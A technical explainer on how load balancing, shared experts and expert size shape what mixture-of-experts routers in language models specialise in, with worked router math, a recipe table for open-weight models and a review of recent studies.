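# How load balancing, shared experts and expert size shape what mixture-of-experts routers specialise in

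## How routing works and what counts as an artefact

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which a small learned component, the router, picks a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, to process each input while the rest stay idle. The idea goes back to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues combined a gating network with a set of local experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes how every expert in that early form usually still ran on every input. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, ran only a handful of experts per input, so that a model could grow without a matching growth in computation. Many large language models now use this design. For example, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them on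 each token (a word or a piece of one).

Anyone with access to a model's weights can log which experts process which tokens. Researchers use these logs to see what the model groups together, such as whether code and poetry go to different experts or whether all commas go to the same one. But the people who train these models also influence the router for reasons that have little to do with language. They make it spread tokens evenly or cap how many tokens each expert may take, and these measures can create or erase groupings.

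### The layer and its router

Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token's hidden state (its vector of numbers) separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them, called experts, and adds a router.

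The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by a token's hidden state gives one raw score for each expert. A softmax turns the N raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one; some models use a sigmoid instead, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 on its own. The result is the gate score. Top-K routing keeps the K experts with the highest gate scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, each weighted by its gate score. In notation close to that of Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*:

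$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_t} s_{i,t}\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(u_t), \qquad s_{i,t} = G(u_t^{\top} e_i)$$

Here u_t is the hidden state of token t as it enters the layer, e_i is the router's row for expert i, G is the softmax or sigmoid, and 𝒯_t is the set of K chosen experts. The first term, u_t, is the residual connection, which carries the hidden state past the experts unchanged.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) illustrates such a layer with four experts and the token "More". Its model uses K = 1, but this example uses K = 2 and invented raw scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax turns these into gate scores of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, and only experts 1 and 2 run. The layer's output is the original hidden state, plus 0.61 times the output of expert 1, plus 0.22 times the output of expert 2. Some models rescale the surviving scores to sum to one, which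 here would give 0.73 and 0.27. The next MoE layer has its own experts and its own router, which makes a new choice.

During training, only the chosen experts learn from a token, so experts 3 and 4 learn nothing from "More", even though they might have become useful for it.

### Why designers even out the load

An expert's load is the share of routing slots that it receives over a given set of tokens. A set of T tokens fills KT slots, so an equal share is 1/N. Wang, Gao and colleagues summarise the imbalance of a layer with a number that they call MaxVio, for maximal violation:

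$$\mathrm{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i \mathrm{load}_i - 1/N}{1/N}$$

A MaxVio of 0 means a perfectly even load, and 1 means the busiest expert receives twice its equal share. The maximum is N/K − 1, which a layer reaches when every token selects the same expert. Load and MaxVio are both measured over a particular set of tokens, and the same router can look even over a large set and very uneven over a small one.

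Without balancing, routers tend to distribute tokens very unevenly. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the gating network came to consistently give large weights to the same few experts. They attributed this to a feedback loop in which an expert that gets more tokens trains faster, produces better outputs and so gets still more tokens, which ends in routing collapse. They trained one architecture with different strengths of balancing. With no balancing, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load (a MaxVio of 16.8) and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 39.8. Every version with some balancing had a perplexity of 35.6 or 35.7, and its busiest expert carried between 1.07 and 1.47 times the average load. These were recurrent networks, but the finding also held for transformers, and some form of balancing has been standard since.

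Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the loop to two experts and one equation. Let y be the difference between their scores. Then

$$\dot{y} = a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h$$

where a is the boost that an expert gets from being chosen, γ the rate at which scores decay, T the temperature of the softmax (higher means softer choices) and h any standing advantage of one expert. With h = 0, the balanced state y = 0 is stable as long as a does not exceed 2γT. Above that threshold it becomes unstable and two lopsided states take its place, so that a small asymmetry in the data or in the initial weights decides which expert wins. Getting back to balance then takes a push past a second threshold. Balancing works in this picture as negative feedback. Kiselev offers the equation as one possible mechanism, well short of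 a theory of full-size training, but it does suggest some caution about reading meaning into the busiest expert of a poorly balanced model. It may owe its position to the starting weights.

Balance is also needed to use hardware efficiently. Large models keep different experts on different devices, and a step of computation finishes only when the busiest device does. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists both this reason and the training one, but they require different kinds of balance. The load has to be roughly even over the course of training for every expert to learn, and even among the tokens processed at the same moment to keep the devices busy. A router that sends all code to the same two experts can meet the first requirement, if the corpus contains the right amount of code, and still fail the second whenever a batch consists mostly of code.

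### The choices in a recipe

The oldest remedy still in wide use is a balancing loss. Designers add this penalty to the training objective, and it grows when experts with a heavy load also have high average gate scores. Its gradient changes the router's weights. Designers set the penalty's strength and its balancing window, which is the set of tokens over which the load is counted. The window can be one sequence, the micro-batch on a single device, or the global batch across all devices.

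Wang, Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a balancing bias, a number for each expert that the layer adds to the expert's gate score when selecting experts but not when weighting their outputs. After each training batch, the layer lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed step and raises the bias of underloaded ones. This adjustment produces no gradient, but the bias still affects which tokens each expert sees and therefore what it learns.

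An expert's capacity is the maximum number of tokens it can process in a batch. Fedus and colleagues set it by dividing the number of tokens in the batch by the number of experts and multiplying by a capacity factor. With 800 tokens, four experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert can process at most 250 tokens. Any further tokens routed to that expert skip it and pass through the residual connection, which is called token dropping. "Dropless" implementations have no such limit.

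A shared expert runs on every token, whatever the router computes. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) call such experts generalists in *Slicing and Dicing*. Designers intend shared experts to handle what all tokens need, which would leave the routed experts, the ones the router chooses among, free for narrower work. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B is a recent model without a shared expert.

Granularity concerns how finely a designer cuts a fixed budget of expert parameters. Eight experts with two active can become 32 experts of a quarter the size with eight active. The computation per token stays the same, and so does the active fraction K/N, but the router now chooses among smaller pieces and can combine them in many more ways. (Li, Rothermel and colleagues use the word for the size of an expert relative to an ordinary feed-forward network, so their number falls as the cut gets finer. Here higher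 granularity means more and smaller experts.)

A training recipe that distorts routing often has no obvious effect on the quality of the model. Across more than 2,000 training runs, Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that shared experts and load-balancing settings had small effects on prediction loss compared with the number and size of experts. They did not measure specialisation, and loss is a poor proxy for it. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained 98 small models that differed in how they balanced load. The trade-off between specialisation and even use of experts tracked validation loss closely on a specially built corpus, but not when they trained the same 98 configurations on an ordinary mix of training data.

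### Kinds of specialisation

Specialisation means that the choice of expert depends on some property of the input, and a claim about it is hard to assess without knowing which property. Most people have domain in mind, such as code, mathematics, legal text or Thai. An expert may also specialise in particular tokens, such as the comma or the word "the", wherever they occur. Or it may specialise in tokens that share a function, which can be linguistic (opening a clause, completing a name) or computational (needing the same processing in the next layer).

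A load-balancing recipe can suppress one kind of specialisation and leave another nearly intact. Falke and colleagues built a corpus from Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, and a layer with 32 experts, of which each token uses four. The ideal division gives each language its own four experts. Over a global batch with equal amounts of each language, that division is perfectly balanced and MaxVio is zero. Within a single Thai article, however, four experts each take a quarter of the slots, compared with an equal share of one thirty-second, and MaxVio is 7. Balancing within each sequence therefore penalises a router that separates the languages cleanly. It interferes much less with specialisation by token type, because nearly every sequence contains commas, digits, articles and verbs, and a router can send each type to its own experts and still come close to an even load in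 every sequence.

Qiu and colleagues saw roughly this. When they balanced load within each micro-batch, expert use hardly differed between code, mathematics and English literature. They connect this to earlier reports that MoE models specialise by token but little by domain. When they balanced load over the global batch, clear domain experts appeared.

One model can also mix these kinds of specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text and followed it through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The two uses shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers, as context came to matter more. Even a corpus built for clean domains contains tokens that belong to none of them. Falke and colleagues got their worst result when they forced every token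 to go to its language's experts, and their best when they did this for about half the tokens and let the router assign the rest.

An expert may also have no single theme. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features that each ideally stand for one concept, to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. If each expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features should fall into one cluster of meaning. They fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. The experts were therefore more coherent than chance, but far from having one subject each. The paper gives two possible reasons. The model may have learned to put unrelated features in the same expert because they rarely occur together and so interfere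 little. Alternatively, the training recipe may be responsible, because balancing over small batches scatters each domain across all the experts. Measurements on two finished models are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Why anyone reads routing

Routing appeals to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, because it is easy to record. The record consists of the numbers of the K chosen experts for each token at each layer. Collecting it requires no additional training, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to be trained before it can be used. The router is also tiny, making up 0.018% of all parameters in the larger model in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025).

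There is a mathematical reason to think that routing records reflect how a model represents tokens. Because the router is a linear map, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar raw scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a bound of this kind and confirm the pattern on five models. Very different scores are therefore good evidence that the model represents two tokens differently. But tokens with quite different hidden states may also get similar scores, so a shared expert is only weak evidence that the model treats them alike. Top-K selection weakens the link a little further, because two nearly identical tokens can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The three researchers doubt that people can learn much from the patterns. When different models answered the same question, their experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

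### Two kinds of artefact and a test

A training artefact is a routing pattern, or the absence of one, that is real in the weights but caused by a balancing or architecture choice. For example, the routers in Qiu and colleagues' micro-batch models spread code over all the experts, and no better measurement would find domain experts in them. Separation between code and prose appeared when the balancing window was widened, so the data did give the model a reason to separate them.

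A measurement artefact appears in the routing statistics but not in the router's own scores. The token "More" from the earlier example has gate scores of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. If the layer adds a balancing bias of −0.20 for the overloaded expert 1 and +0.15 for the underloaded expert 3, the sums are 0.41, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.03, so the layer selects experts 1 and 3. A log of selected experts then pairs "More" with expert 3, although the router scored expert 2 higher. The log correctly records which experts ran, but finding the router's own scores requires reading the gate scores before the bias is added.

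Training artefacts have no such simple remedy. The working test is whether the pattern would change if one choice in the training recipe changed while the data and the language-modelling objective (predicting the next token) stayed fixed. Qiu and colleagues come close to running this test, since they trained models of the same design on the same data and varied the window. Comparisons between released models usually don't meet this standard. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the router of gpt-oss-20b suppresses a direction that the hidden states of all tokens share, and that the router of Trinity-Mini-Base does not. The first model used a balancing loss and the second a balancing bias, which fits their theory that the loss causes the suppression. But the two models also used different optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights), so the comparison alone doesn't show which difference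 mattered.

The test compares patterns of routing, such as how sharply code separates from prose, because experts are numbered arbitrarily and expert 17 in one run does not correspond to expert 17 in the next. Two runs that differ only in their random seed show how much variation to ignore. There is no recipe-free model to compare against, because turning balancing off tends to cause collapse, which reflects the data no more than an enforced even load does. "Learned from the data" can therefore only mean that a pattern persists across the recipes that train well, which is a matter of degree. Few readers can retrain the model themselves, so they have to rely on other people's controlled runs, mostly on much smaller models. Falke and colleagues checked their finding about the balancing window on models 35 times larger, with 9.6 billion parameters. Wider windows helped there too, but at that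 size the team reports prediction loss and infers the specialisation from it.

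## Finding out how a model was balanced

The first step in judging whether a routing pattern comes from the data or from the training recipe is to write the recipe down. These are the entries to record and the places to look for them:

| What to record | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Routed experts N, active experts K, shared experts | Configuration file, technical report |
| Which layers have a learned router | Configuration file, inference code |
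| Gate function (softmax, sigmoid or other) | Inference code, technical report |
| Balancing bias | Released weights; its step size in the report or training code |
| Restricted expert groups | Configuration file, inference code |
| Balancing loss and its coefficient | Technical report, training code |
| Balancing window | Training code, occasionally the report |
| Capacity limit or dropless training | Technical report, training code |
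| Router z-loss | Technical report, training code |
| Upcycling | Technical report, sometimes traces in the weights |

Restricted expert groups limit each token to experts from a few groups, usually grouped by machine, to reduce communication. The router z-loss penalises large raw scores to keep training numerically stable. It doesn't directly even out the load, but researchers call both it and the balancing loss "auxiliary" losses, so saying only that a model used an auxiliary loss is ambiguous. Upcycling creates each layer's experts by copying the single feed-forward network in that layer of a trained dense model.

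### What the released files show

A model's release has to include everything that affects how the finished model computes its output, because nobody could run the model without it. This includes N, K, the shared experts, the gate, any restriction to groups, and the balancing bias, which still affects which experts are selected after training. The release may omit choices that mattered only during training.

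Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes its router. The router computes a sigmoid score for each of 896 experts and uses a balancing bias when it picks the top 16. Two shared experts run alongside. These details don't show how Moonshot set the biases. The launch announcement from Kimi (2026), the Moonshot team behind the model, describes a method called Quantile Balancing, which derives the allocation of tokens from the quantiles of the router's scores instead of making small repeated adjustments. The two accounts are consistent if the quantiles determine the bias.

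The gate function matters to anyone who compares scores or biases across models. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a sigmoid. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its successor takes the square root of a softplus instead:

$$s = \sqrt{\ln(1 + e^{x})}$$

A raw score of 0 gives 0.83 and a raw score of 10 gives 3.16, where a sigmoid would give 0.50 and just under 1. A balancing bias of 0.1 therefore doesn't have the same strength in the two models.

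Configuration files are less reliable for settings that matter only in training. A balancing loss has no role at inference, so a coefficient in a released model's configuration may be a default that a software library supplies for fine-tuning. It is evidence about pretraining only if the technical report or the training code gives the same number. Inference code may also omit a capacity limit that applied in training, so the absence of a limit there does not show that the model was trained without one.

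Training configurations can also omit a balancing mechanism that is switched on. The Kempner Institute's *Aux loss and balancing* documents KempnerForge, a framework for training mixture-of-experts models. Its sigmoid router always comes with a balancing bias, and the code fixes the bias's update step at 0.001, so the step size doesn't appear in the settings. The softmax router always comes with a balancing loss. Sigmoid routers can also use a sequence-level loss, but it must be switched on. The settings for the two losses, `moe_aux_loss_weight` and `moe_sequence_aux_loss_weight`, are easy to mix up.

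### What reports leave out

The balancing window is the hardest entry to fill in. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) puts almost the whole recipe for OLMoE-1B-7B into one table, including a balancing-loss weight of 0.01 and a z-loss weight of 0.001, but the table omits the window. In this case a reader can find it in the training code, which the team also released. Such code shows whether the devices add up their load counts before they compute the loss. If they don't, the window is no larger than the micro-batch on one device.

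Less is disclosed about other models. The training-recipe section of *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, but no balancing method. With sequences of 4,096 tokens and batches of 67 million tokens, a balancing loss computed over the global batch would cover about 16,000 times as many tokens as one computed over a single sequence. Without knowing which was used, or whether there was a balancing loss at all, a reader can't tell how free the router was to send different domains to different experts.

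Even a stated window can be hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V4 has a small sequence-level balancing loss, but its training sequences grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. DeepSeek also packs documents from different sources into one sequence. If the loss is calculated over the whole packed sequence, it encourages an even load over something closer to a single document early in training and over a mixture of documents later.

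The label "loss-free" causes a similar problem. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek found the bias insufficient by itself and paired it with a balancing loss of reduced weight. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists DeepSeek-V3 as an example of balancing without an auxiliary loss. A reader who takes the label literally would wrongly rule out weak sequence-level pressure.

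Some reports also describe choices that a standard checklist would miss. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function assigns experts according to the token's ID number. A log of those layers will show every comma going to the same experts, but the model did not learn this pattern. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that takes both text and images and keeps a separate set of balancing biases for each. These biases push every expert towards an equal share of the text tokens and an equal share of the image tokens, so a lack of image experts in that model would be little evidence about the data. When the training loss jumped suddenly, DeepSeek-V4's developers temporarily used an older copy of the model's parameters to choose experts, a technique they call Anticipatory Routing. Its effect on specialisation is unknown.

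The record should also name the exact release. OLMoE-1B-7B has a September 2024 version and a January 2025 version, and the September version also has a fine-tuned variant. A pretraining recipe doesn't fully describe a model that its developers later fine-tuned.

### Upcycled models

Upcycling affects how to read a routing pattern because the experts start out identical. Suppose that all N experts are copies of one network F and that the layer rescales the K surviving gate scores to sum to one. Then

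$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \tilde{s}_i\,F(u) = F(u)\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \tilde{s}_i = F(u)$$

where the s̃ are the rescaled gate scores. The output is the same whichever experts the router picks. At that moment the next-token objective therefore exerts no pull on the router, and a balancing loss, if the recipe has one, is the only thing that changes it. (Without rescaling, the router can affect the size of the output but not its direction.) The experts begin to differ once they have trained on different tokens, and which tokens they get first depends on the router's starting weights and on balancing.

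The second complication is that the hidden states already carry the structure that the dense model learned. Even a router with random weights gives similar raw scores to similar hidden states. If the dense model represented Thai and Python differently, such a router will tend to send them to different experts before any training. A clean split between domains in an upcycled model may therefore show only that the dense model represented them differently. Comparing the trained router with a random one on the same hidden states would help to separate what the router learned from what the hidden states already carried.

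If a model's report doesn't say whether its experts were upcycled (copied from a dense model), the weights may help to show it. Experts that start from independent random weights are unlikely to match unit by unit, so a strong match between the same positions in different experts suggests that they were copied from the same original. The absence of a match is weaker evidence, since developers can shuffle or partly reset the copies. Muennighoff and colleagues found that upcycling had limited benefits except on small compute budgets, and trained OLMoE from scratch. Upcycling is therefore most worth checking for in models whose developers had little compute and a good dense model to start from.

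### Recipes of open models

The table below lists the recipes of ten open-weight models. The developer may have disclosed a value marked "unknown", and anyone with the weights can fill in a missing number of shared experts. Several rows for older models rely on a survey that Li completed with help from Codex, an AI tool, so they are worth checking against the developers' own documents.

| Model | N | K | K/N | Shared | Balancing | Other choices | Source |
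|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | none | unknown | unknown | Li |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | none | loss, weight 0.01; window unknown | dropless; z-loss 0.001; not upcycled | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 | bias plus weak loss | restricted groups; first 3 layers dense | *Kimi K2*; *DeepSeek-V4*; Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | none | loss over the global batch; weight unknown | unknown | Li; Xu and colleagues |
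| gpt-oss-120B | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | unknown | unknown (a loss in the smaller gpt-oss-20b) | unknown | Li; for the loss, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% | 1 | unknown | no restricted groups; first layer dense | *Kimi K2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 | bias, step 0.001, plus sequence loss, weight 0.0001 | no limit on machines; first 3 layers hashed | *DeepSeek-V4* |
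| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 | as V4-Flash | as V4-Flash | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 | separate text and image biases, step 0.001, plus sequence loss, weight 0.0001 | every layer has experts | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 | bias; Quantile Balancing; any loss unknown | routed experts read a compressed hidden state | *GC-MoE K3*; Kimi |

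All four 2026 models in the table have at least one shared expert and use a balancing bias. The three from DeepSeek also keep a small sequence-level loss, so DeepSeek no longer chooses between a loss and a bias. But the four models come from only two developers, and other recent open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6, may differ.

Developers differ on whether to use shared experts. Xu and colleagues list one in Meta's Llama 4 and two in Moonshot's Kimi-VL, but none in Qwen3-VL. Alibaba dropped the shared expert from Qwen3-235B-A22B and relied on balancing over the global batch, and Muennighoff and colleagues left it out of OLMoE after finding it ineffective in their experiments. There is a clearer trend in the fraction of experts active for each token, which has fallen from 25% in Mixtral to around 2% or less in the 2026 models. Moonshot's researchers give a reason in the report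 on their later Kimi K2 model. In their small-scale experiments, prediction loss kept falling as they added experts while holding the number of active ones fixed.

Most pairs of models in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one choice. Comparing Qwen3-235B-A22B with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't cleanly test loss against bias, because Qwen3 has 128 experts and no shared expert, while DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts, a shared expert and restricted groups, and their training data differ too. Mixtral differs even more from the later models. Even Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, which share a developer, differ in N, K, the number of shared experts and the input to the routed experts.

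Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 are a closer match, with 61 layers, eight active experts and one shared expert each. They still differ in number of experts, grouping, optimiser and data, and we can't draw any conclusion about balancing from them because Kimi K2's balancing entry has a gap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are the best match, with the same gate, balancing settings, hashed layers and number of active experts. Pro has 384 routed experts to Flash's 256, but its experts are also 50% wider, its hidden states are 7,168 numbers long instead of 4,096, and it has 61 layers instead of 43. If the two models route differently, the cause could be the number of experts, their size or the scale of the whole model.

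## How a balancing loss changes the router

Of the balancing methods in these recipes, only the balancing loss directly changes the router's weights. Its effects therefore stay in the finished model's gate scores and can't be undone at inference, whereas a balancing bias can be set to zero.

Most versions in use follow the formula in Fedus and colleagues' *Switch Transformers*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

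Here f_i is the load of expert i over the batch, P_i is its average gate score over the same tokens (from a softmax over all N experts), and α is the strength. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used two penalties, one on how much the experts' total gate scores varied and one on how much their loads varied. GShard, a translation system from Google, introduced the product of load and average gate score, and Fedus and colleagues adopted it.

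A perfectly even load gives a loss of exactly α, because every f_i is then 1/N and the P_i sum to one. But the loss is also α whenever all experts have the same average gate score, however uneven the load. A balancing loss close to α in a training log is therefore weak evidence of balance, and MaxVio is the better number to check.

### The push on a single token

An expert's load is a count, so a tiny change in a score usually leaves it unchanged and it contributes no gradient. Only the average gate scores do. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, work out what this means for one token. In a batch of T tokens, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's gate score s_i is αN f_i/T. A change in the raw score z_k of expert k changes all the gate scores at once, by s_k(1 − s_k) for expert k itself and by −s_i s_k for every other expert i.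 Combining the two gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\, s_k \Big( f_k - \sum_{i} s_i f_i \Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the average load of the experts, weighted by this token's gate scores. The table shows an example for one token in a layer with four experts, where the weighted average load is 0.32. The token's gate scores happen to equal the batch averages, so the same sum can be used to calculate the loss, which is 4 × 0.32 × α, or 1.28α.

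| Expert | Load | Gate score | Gradient, in units of α/T | Effect on the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.288 | falls |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.024 | rises slightly |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.176 | rises |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.088 | rises |

The loss raises expert 2's score even though its load is above the equal share of 0.25, because the loss lowers a score only when the expert's load exceeds 0.32. Experts 3 and 4 have equally low loads, but the loss pushes expert 3's score up twice as strongly because its gate score for this token is twice as high. An expert with a gate score near zero gets almost no push, so the loss is slow to bring back an expert that has stopped receiving tokens.

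The formula does not include the token's content, so a comma and a Thai noun with the same four gate scores get the same push. The loss mostly moves tokens that have no gate score close to 1. If the example token's scores were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the gradient for expert 1 would drop from 0.288 to 0.039.

### Directions that all tokens share

Since a raw score is the product of the hidden state u_t and the expert's row e_k, the gradient on the row is the push on each token times that token's hidden state, summed over the batch. Early in training, when all gate scores are still close to 1/N, this sum is approximately

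$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}}{\partial e_k} \approx \alpha \Big( f_k - \frac{1}{N} \Big)\, \bar{u}$$

where ū is the average hidden state of the batch. Training moves the row of an overloaded expert away from that average and the row of an underloaded expert towards it. At this stage the loss acts only along the direction that the tokens have in common.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a result about where such pressure leads. They write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is a part that all tokens share and ξ is whatever distinguishes the token, averaging to zero over the batch. They also replace the usual loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the average gate scores and a uniform distribution. When raw scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, the ξ terms cancel in the average, and the loss reduces to

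$$\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{k} \big( e_k^{\top}\mu - \overline{e^{\top}\mu} \big)^2$$

where the bar denotes the average over experts. A router that comes close to minimising this must give the shared part nearly the same raw score for every expert. Adding 5 to all of a token's raw scores changes neither the softmax nor the top K, so the shared part no longer has any influence on routing, and the router decides by ξ alone.

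The proof assumes that raw scores are close enough together for the softmax to be nearly linear, but a confident router needs large differences between them. The proof also leaves out the next-token objective. The three researchers therefore expect real routers to suppress the shared direction only partly.

Whether this harms specialisation depends on what the tokens in the batch share. In a varied batch, μ contains what all text has in common, which can't help the router separate code from prose. In a batch of only Python, μ also contains the features that mark the tokens as Python, so the loss trains the router to ignore those features too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this may be why narrow balancing windows erase domain experts.

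They checked this on released models by comparing gpt-oss-20b, whose router suppresses the shared direction, with Trinity-Mini-Base, whose router does not. On 16 sequences of web text, the hidden states of different tokens in gpt-oss-20b grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not. In Trinity-Mini-Base the hidden states don't grow more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight-16B-A3B, which share an architecture, show the same contrast between a model with the loss and one without.

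The second pair doesn't remove the earlier doubt about the optimisers, because both models trained with the balancing loss used AdamW and both trained without it used Muon. The choice of optimiser clearly affects the hidden states. In one comparison of two models with the same architecture, hidden-state vectors had lengths of 25 to 35 under AdamW and 12 to 14 under Muon.

### Router rows and the experts behind them

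In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) compared models that used the same optimiser. They first note that when a token goes to expert i, the gradient of the next-token objective changes both the router's row for that expert and the expert's own input weights by multiples of the token's hidden state. Tokens that go elsewhere change neither. Over training, the row and the input weights both become weighted sums of the same tokens' hidden states, which they call geometric coupling.

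If that is right, a token with a high raw score for an expert should also produce strong activations inside it. Ahrac and colleagues found this correlation in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In OLMoE, they also removed the part of each expert's input along its router row, without changing which experts were chosen. In 15 of 16 layers, this increased the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing each of 32 control directions. They also trained a model without a learned router, in which each expert's row was a running average of the hidden states it had received. Its training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of balancing bias. So a router row is largely a summary of the tokens its expert was sent, including any that balancing sent there.

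A balancing loss interferes with the coupling because it uses the gate scores of all N experts. Suppose the layer in the worked example selects two experts per token and sends a token to experts 1 and 2. The loss also moves the router rows of experts 3 and 4 towards that token's hidden state, although those experts never process it.

Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens, one with the balancing loss and the other with a balancing bias. They compared the rows of each router by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the three layers they examined, the average similarity between different rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias. They conclude that the loss breaks the coupling and erodes specialisation.

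Saying that a balancing loss "breaks" the coupling seems too strong, because OLMoE-1B-7B trained with one throughout and still showed the coupling. Attributing the similarity to the balancing loss is also a problem, because the run with the loss also had a router z-loss and the run with the bias did not.

### What the z-loss does

For a batch of T tokens, the router z-loss, which Zoph and colleagues introduced, is

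$$\mathcal{L}_{z} = \frac{\beta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_{j,t}} \Big)^2$$

where β is its weight. The token "More", with raw scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, has a logarithm of 2.49 and a penalty of 6.2β. Subtracting 2.49 from all four scores removes the penalty entirely and leaves the gate scores as they were. In principle, then, the z-loss doesn't limit how decisively a router can choose. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding it gave OLMoE fewer spikes in training and a lower prediction loss, at the price of about 2% of training speed. That comparison concerned stability and quality, and it leaves open what the z-loss does to specialisation.

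The gradients suggest that the z-loss, more than the balancing loss, made the rows similar in Ahrac and colleagues' experiment. For any token, the balancing loss's pushes on the N raw scores add up to zero, as they do in the table above. Some rows move towards the hidden state and others away from it, so under plain gradient descent the average of all the rows stays where it was. The z-loss gradient on the raw score of expert k is

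$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{z}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{2\beta}{T}\, s_k \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

which has the same sign for every expert. With 64 experts and raw scores near zero, the logarithm is about 4.2, and training moves every row away from the token's hidden state. Repeated over many tokens, this gives all the rows a common component, and a common component is what raises their cosine similarity. AdamW rescales the update of each weight, so the argument isn't exact. A run with the balancing loss and no z-loss would settle the matter.

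A common component also matters less than it would seem from the similarity figures, because it adds the same amount to every expert's raw score and so doesn't affect top-K selection. If each row is the sum of a shared vector and an individual part, all at right angles to one another, a similarity of 0.63 means that the shared vector is about 1.3 times as long as each individual part. But the router's ability to tell tokens apart depends on the individual parts, which a cosine doesn't measure separately. The two models also predicted text almost equally well, with training perplexities of 15.09 and 15.01.

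Ahrac and colleagues attribute the similarity between router rows to a component along the average hidden state that all the rows acquire. This is also hard to reconcile with Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's finding that the router in gpt-oss-20b, another model trained with a balancing loss, gives that direction unusually little weight. Differences in z-loss use, optimiser settings or data might explain the discrepancy.

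### Tokens near the cut-off

Hua, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Input Domain Aware MoE* that the balancing loss makes routing indecisive. They think it pushes tokens from overloaded experts towards underloaded ones until many tokens sit near the boundary between two experts. Small changes in the input or the weights can then switch a token's expert, which would make training less stable and routing less meaningful. Their evidence that tokens gather near these boundaries is a schematic drawing and a heat map of gate scores for one input sequence. Their models process images as well as text.

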